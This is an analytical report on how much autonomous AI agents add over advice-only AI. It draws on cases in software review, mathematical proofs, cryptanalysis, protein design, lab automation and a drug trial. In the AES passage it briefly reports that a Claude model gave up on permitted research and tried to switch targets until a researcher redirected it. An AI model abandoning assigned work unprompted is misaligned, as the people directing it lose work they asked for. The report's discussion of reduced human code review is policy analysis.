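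Use of the new software did not increase. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 per cent in January 2025 to 86 per cent at the end of the period.

Demirer and colleagues argue that this rules out the possibility that the new apps suit people's particular needs better, but that conclusion is too strong. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number reaching that threshold would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Some of those could be excellent replacements for apps people already used, leaving total use unchanged.

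The flat totals could mean people are building apps nobody wants, which would be a shortage of judgement. They could also mean good apps are getting lost in a crowded store, or people haven't had time to find them yet. An agent that could publish apps by itself would add to the 100,000 but wouldn't obviously solve any of these problems.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses private records from a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got approved and merged into the main code. The company paid for unlimited use of coding tools, so conditions were about as favourable as they could be.

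The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The typical pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines, so developers hadn't met the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, though other methods gave smaller gains. The gain was 44 per cent in projects created since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, which could be due to chance.

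The study can't separate the benefit of agents from the benefit of simpler suggestions. The developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with AI, before the target and Claude Code after it, so the researchers treated the first use of either as the start of AI use. The records can show what happened to the people who had to check all this code.

The whole company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped mainly by automating more of the reviewing.

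| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't show that people reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed 211 of these, up from 89, and commented on 65, up from 39. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

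Reviews that involved discussion also got slower. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests with a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The average developer's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856, or roughly $19 per pull request, not counting reviewers' time.

Despite the lighter review, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But reversals are a crude measure, because a developer may repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, or not discover the fault for a year. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times as AI use rose, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs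 were old or new.

### Whether review is just the next step to automate

He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to produce. This supports the view that judgement is scarcer than execution. Someone has to decide whether a change is safe, fits the rest of the program and was worth making, and the number of people who can do so grew much more slowly than the amount of code.

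The same records also support the opposite view, that review was just the next job for software to take over. Within months of the new target, software was reviewing more of the company's pull requests than people were. The GitHub data show a similar progression, from autocomplete that helped with one stage, to supervised agents that helped with several, to autonomous agents that could produce the whole pull request. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow if AI moves into the remaining stages.

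Some of the remaining work doesn't require judgement. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI doesn't yet do well. GitLab, which sells development tools, surveyed 1,528 software professionals, and 85 per cent agreed that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to IT Brew. GitLab's list of the places where work gets stuck includes security scanning and deployment, much of which is routine.

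If the human reviewers had been supplying judgement that software couldn't replace, the company should have merged more bad code as they did less. The rate of reversals stayed steady, which is some evidence that software could replace their judgement, at least for many ordinary changes. But the company may have kept its best reviewers on the riskiest changes, in which case the average rate would be a poor measure of how much their judgement was worth. AI was also weak at deciding which results matter in Epoch's tests, and that weakness would do more harm in choosing what to build than in spotting a missing bracket.

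The review figures allow a rough estimate of how much a rule that a person must look at every change would have reduced this company's output. If people could review no more than the 211 pull requests they did, the company would have stopped there instead of reaching 310, so skipping human review would have allowed about 47 per cent more pull requests. The true difference was probably smaller, because most human reviews were approvals without a comment, and reviewers could have clicked through more of them. A rule that people read each change carefully would have reduced output far more, but it might also have caught more mistakes.

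That estimate concerns permission to merge code without human review, which the company could have given even if people had typed every line. But the permission became more valuable as AI wrote more of the code. In early 2025, skipping human review spared people from looking at 11 of every 100 pull requests. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people were spared from looking at 99 of those 310.

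### How quickly companies reorganise

Even when AI can do a job, a company may take a long time to change the work around it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. The article announces a new research organisation and sets out its founders' views, and offers little new evidence on the pace of change. But the software company fits the argument fairly well. Even with unlimited access to the tools and pressure from its leaders, it took ten months to double its pull requests and had to rebuild its review process during that time.

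Kapoor and colleagues also object to treating bottlenecks as fixed. They write that identifying a delay, such as slow clinical trials for new drugs, is only the "starting point", because regulators and companies can then ask how to speed up trials without making them less safe. Demirer made similar suggestions about software to Eastwood, proposing smaller teams and more people to merge, release and maintain code.

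An advice-only company could make many of these changes, such as hiring more reviewers, moving programmers into testing or using AI to explain each code change more clearly. If companies generally reorganise slowly, they would lose less from forbidding AI to act in the first few years, because they wouldn't yet be getting the full benefit of agents. But some of the most productive changes may remove a person from a step altogether, as this company did with a third of its pull requests, and an advice-only rule would prevent those.

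How soon that would matter depends partly on which steps AI can learn to do well. Like METR, Kapoor and colleagues see AI doing better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and they think the gap is growing. So agents will probably take over more testing and routine review before they can reliably choose what to build.

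## Research cases where the answer was enough and where it was not

An AI's answer is the finished product in some research projects, but only the start of years of physical work in others. Several cases from 2026 range from a mathematical proof that a computer can check to a drug whose developer hopes for approval in 2030.

AI companies publicised most of these cases after they went well, so the cases can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. OpenAI, for example, set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and announced a solution to one. Anthropic fully described the two strongest attacks its model had found on encryption methods, but described several others only briefly.

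### Proofs that a computer can check

The invariant subspace problem concerns bounded linear operators, which move the points of a space linearly and stretch lengths by no more than a fixed factor. For decades, mathematicians asked whether every such operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, must map some smaller subspace other than the single point zero into itself. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample from an internal Claude model, proving that the answer is no. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*).

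Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. They also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. An outside group, Go Check Yourself, ran that version through three checking programs, and it passed all three (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The group also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already had counterexamples in a broader class of spaces. Someone has to check this because a program can verify a proof without establishing that it answers the question people cared about.

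After that, the problem was settled. If the model had been able to act in the outside world, it could have saved Anthropic only the few minutes it takes to post some files. Mathematicians may still spend years working out how the result fits with the rest of mathematics, but that work is mostly thinking, which an advice-only AI could also help with.

### How 10,000 agents found one proof

The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was also pure information, but the AI took a vast number of actions to find it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it.

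A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after staff launched the first ones, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

Staff steered the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, staff used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Quanta Magazine described the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

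OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, that the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of them, which would cost $6.5 million, more than six times the prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

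The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. If people had passed these on by hand, at ten seconds each, this would have taken 7,500 hours of labor, equivalent to about 85 people working around the clock for the whole 88 hours. At $30 an hour, that would have cost $225,000, which is small compared with the computing bill. This estimate leaves out running the agents' code, which people would also have had to do.

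One person would need about 6.5 million hours, or more than 3,000 working years, to read all 130 billion tokens, assuming three quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. This search would have been impossible if people had to understand each step before the next one began, but waiting for a check of the finished proof would have added only 17 hours.

### Answers that come from acting

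If the AI's knowledge is held fixed, autonomy adds almost nothing in the case of the Navier–Stokes proof, because nobody has to carry out a proof. But the agents gained that knowledge partly by running programs, seeing the results and choosing what to try next. Gwern's second argument, that an AI becomes more intelligent if it can choose its own computations, therefore applies even when no human has to carry out the answer.

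How much an advice-only rule would have hindered the discovery depends on which actions it prohibited. OpenAI could have run the same search under a rule that kept agents inside a sealed computer system and let only the proof out. A rule against running code or sending messages might have prevented the discovery. Under such a rule, an ordinary program could have put millions of questions to a predictor with no goals and used the answers in later questions, but nobody has shown that this would have found the proof.

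The proof is good evidence that an answer alone can be valuable, but weaker evidence that an AI with no agency could have produced it. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal for more than three days, and Bengio and his colleagues want to avoid systems that pursue goals, so they could not simply count the proof as a benefit of their kind of AI.

### One decision about HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. After HAWK survived two years of expert review, Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster way to recover its secret keys.

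The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Several copies of the model read published research, did calculations and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea too early, but another made it work. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

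The attack reduced the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the intended security, but according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a secure version would have been too inefficient to compete. The designers withdrew HAWK instead.

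The withdrawal came about 17 hours after a researcher posted the attack publicly on July 28 (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026). But the designers had already had at least four weeks to consider the attack, because Anthropic had shown it to them in June. Having an agent send the withdrawal notice would have saved only minutes.

The attack on HAWK fits the condition for valuable information well, because it changed a choice and acting on it took almost no work. That was partly due to lucky timing. If HAWK had already been in wide use, companies would have had to update their software and replace HAWK keys, so the same discovery would have required far more execution. An AI that finds faults early can therefore reduce the need for an AI that repairs them.

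Human researchers might soon have found this fault anyway. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had worked on attacking HAWK, thought only one modest step was missing. Leiden University reports that a person reached similar results later the same week. If that person had no help from the AI's attack, the AI may have brought the discovery forward only slightly. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that the last step is often easier and that "the harder part is finding the right direction in the first place".

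### When checking takes longer than finding

The same model also found an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best previous one, but has no practical effect on systems in use.

In this case, most of the delay came from human work after Claude had produced the answer. Claude took about a week to discover the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, checking the method and preparing the paper. If Claude had found the attack instantly, the process would have taken about four weeks instead of five.

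The HAWK attack was easier to check because people could run it from start to finish. Nobody can do that with the AES attack, which requires an attacker to see the encrypted versions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Letting Claude email colleagues or publish the paper would not have helped. A proof that a computer could check might have saved most of the month, and an advice-only AI could write one.

The project also depended on a human decision to keep going. At first, Claude gave up because so many experts had already studied AES. The researcher told it to look for new ideas and, when it later tried to switch to another cipher, not to change the target. These messages contained no mathematics, but without them the search would probably have found nothing. Like Hall and Myers's study of political science, this suggests that AI can be better at answering a hard question than at choosing one. But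 the researcher needed only a few short messages to supply the missing judgement, so it was a minor bottleneck.

### Proteins that someone has to make

A protein design is worth little until a laboratory makes the protein and tests it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, describes proteins designed to bind to chosen targets. Drugs often work by binding to a protein in the body. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

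In the first experiment, 35 of 322 designs bound to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In a second experiment, the designs changed parts of antibodies that already worked, and far more of them succeeded. Anthropic ran a similar test, with results reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, in which Claude designed new proteins without human help and outside laboratories made them.

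| Designs | Tested | Bound to the target | Tests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, new proteins | 322 | 35 (11%) | 9.2 |
| OpenAI, redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) | 1.4 |
| OpenAI, redesigned antibody fragments | 272 | 179 (66%) | 1.5 |
| Claude, new proteins | 1,320 | 354 (27%) | 3.7 |

The rows cannot be used to rank the models, because they cover different targets, some much harder than others. For one target, 40 per cent of the designs from Claude's more advanced model worked, compared with 3.7 per cent of those from entrants in a competition to design proteins for that target. For another, none of Claude's 90 designs worked.

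The last column shows how better advice can replace some human execution. A laboratory that wants one working protein needs to make and test about nine designs at an 11 per cent success rate, but fewer than four at 27 per cent. An AI that could order the tests itself would save some paperwork, but the laboratory would still need to make as many proteins.

### Experiments run by robots

A laboratory can produce more with better designs or by using robots to run more tests. In a project published in February 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

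GPT-5 tried to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without growing living cells. As OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains, each round worked as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures.
2. A program checked that the robots could physically make them.
3. The robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each mixture produced.
4. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch.

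The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. Once GPT-5 had access to a relevant paper, a computer and a web browser, it took three rounds and two months to cut the cost of producing the protein to 40 per cent below the previous best. Experienced staff still handled the ingredients and improved the laboratory procedures, and the result covers only one protein.

OpenAI estimates that an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. If the robots were 100 times as fast, a human team would need almost 17 years to match their two months of work. But a team working by hand would test fewer mixtures and choose them more carefully, so the time saved would depend on how well careful choice could replace testing more of them. OpenAI did not report a matching trial with human technicians or the cost of running the laboratory.

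Access to information also made a large difference. Many of GPT-5's mixtures beat the previous best as soon as it could analyse data on a computer and search for papers, so robots alone probably would not have achieved the same saving.

Robots can also carry out an AI's suggestions without the AI controlling them. A scientist could have read each batch of GPT-5's suggestions and then started the robots. The record-setting rounds took about 20 days each, so a day's delay for approval would have made them only 5 per cent longer, and most of the advantage over a human team would have remained.

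Approval would become a bigger problem as robots made the laboratory faster, even if the AI and the person approving each round stayed the same. Scientists can measure this kind of reaction on the same day, so the 20 days must have included a lot of other work or waiting. If engineers cut each round to one day, a day's wait for approval would double the time.

### Waiting for rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes breathing harder. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9, 2026, that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before a company applies for approval.

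In the trial, 320 patients will receive either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's planned dates, which imply roughly the following stages:

| Stage | Time | What an AI agent could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | 26 months | Contacting hospitals, arranging contracts, finding possible patients |
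| Treating the last patient recruited | 12 months | Nothing |
| Producing the first results | 1 month | Much of the data processing |
| Preparing the application | 3 months | Much of the drafting |
| Review and approval | 6 months | Only the company's replies to questions |

Recruitment is the longest stage. The company expects to need about 50 hospitals or clinics, so each would have to recruit only about one patient every four months. An agent could search medical records and arrange appointments, but doctors would still have to examine people, and patients would have to decide whether to join.

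Suppose an agent halved the recruitment time and cut data processing and drafting from four months to one. Approval would then take 32 months instead of 48. Even if recruitment, data processing and drafting took no time, 18 months would remain. By the three-share arithmetic, the process could then be at most 2.7 times as fast, and reaching that limit would require software to remove every delay in recruitment.

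An advice-only AI could save some of the same time without contacting anyone, because the company could recruit faster if the AI correctly identified the hospitals with the most suitable patients. Only the time an autonomous AI saved beyond that would count as a gain from autonomy.

Saving a proportionally small amount of time could still matter a great deal. Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years, so at least half of the people diagnosed when the trial began may die before the planned approval date in September 2030. If the drug works, making it available 16 months earlier could help many patients.

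AI has already finished the part of the drug's development that it speeds up most. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that the company's record times for producing a drug candidate from scratch were 9 to 18 months, but that after this it was "moving with the speed of traffic". The company identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, almost 11 years before the planned approval. If producing the candidate took 18 months, doing it instantly would shorten that period by only about a seventh.

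But if rentosertib succeeds where other drugs would have failed, the AI's original advice will have been worth far more than the months it saved. If the drug fails, an agent that sped up the trial would only have helped the company learn of the failure sooner.

People may also be able to shorten a stage that no AI agent can. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported that in an earlier trial, patients on the best-performing dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. If regulators accepted 12 weeks of treatment instead of 52, the process would be about nine months shorter without any AI taking action. But regulators would then know much less about whether the benefit lasts and about side effects that take longer to appear.
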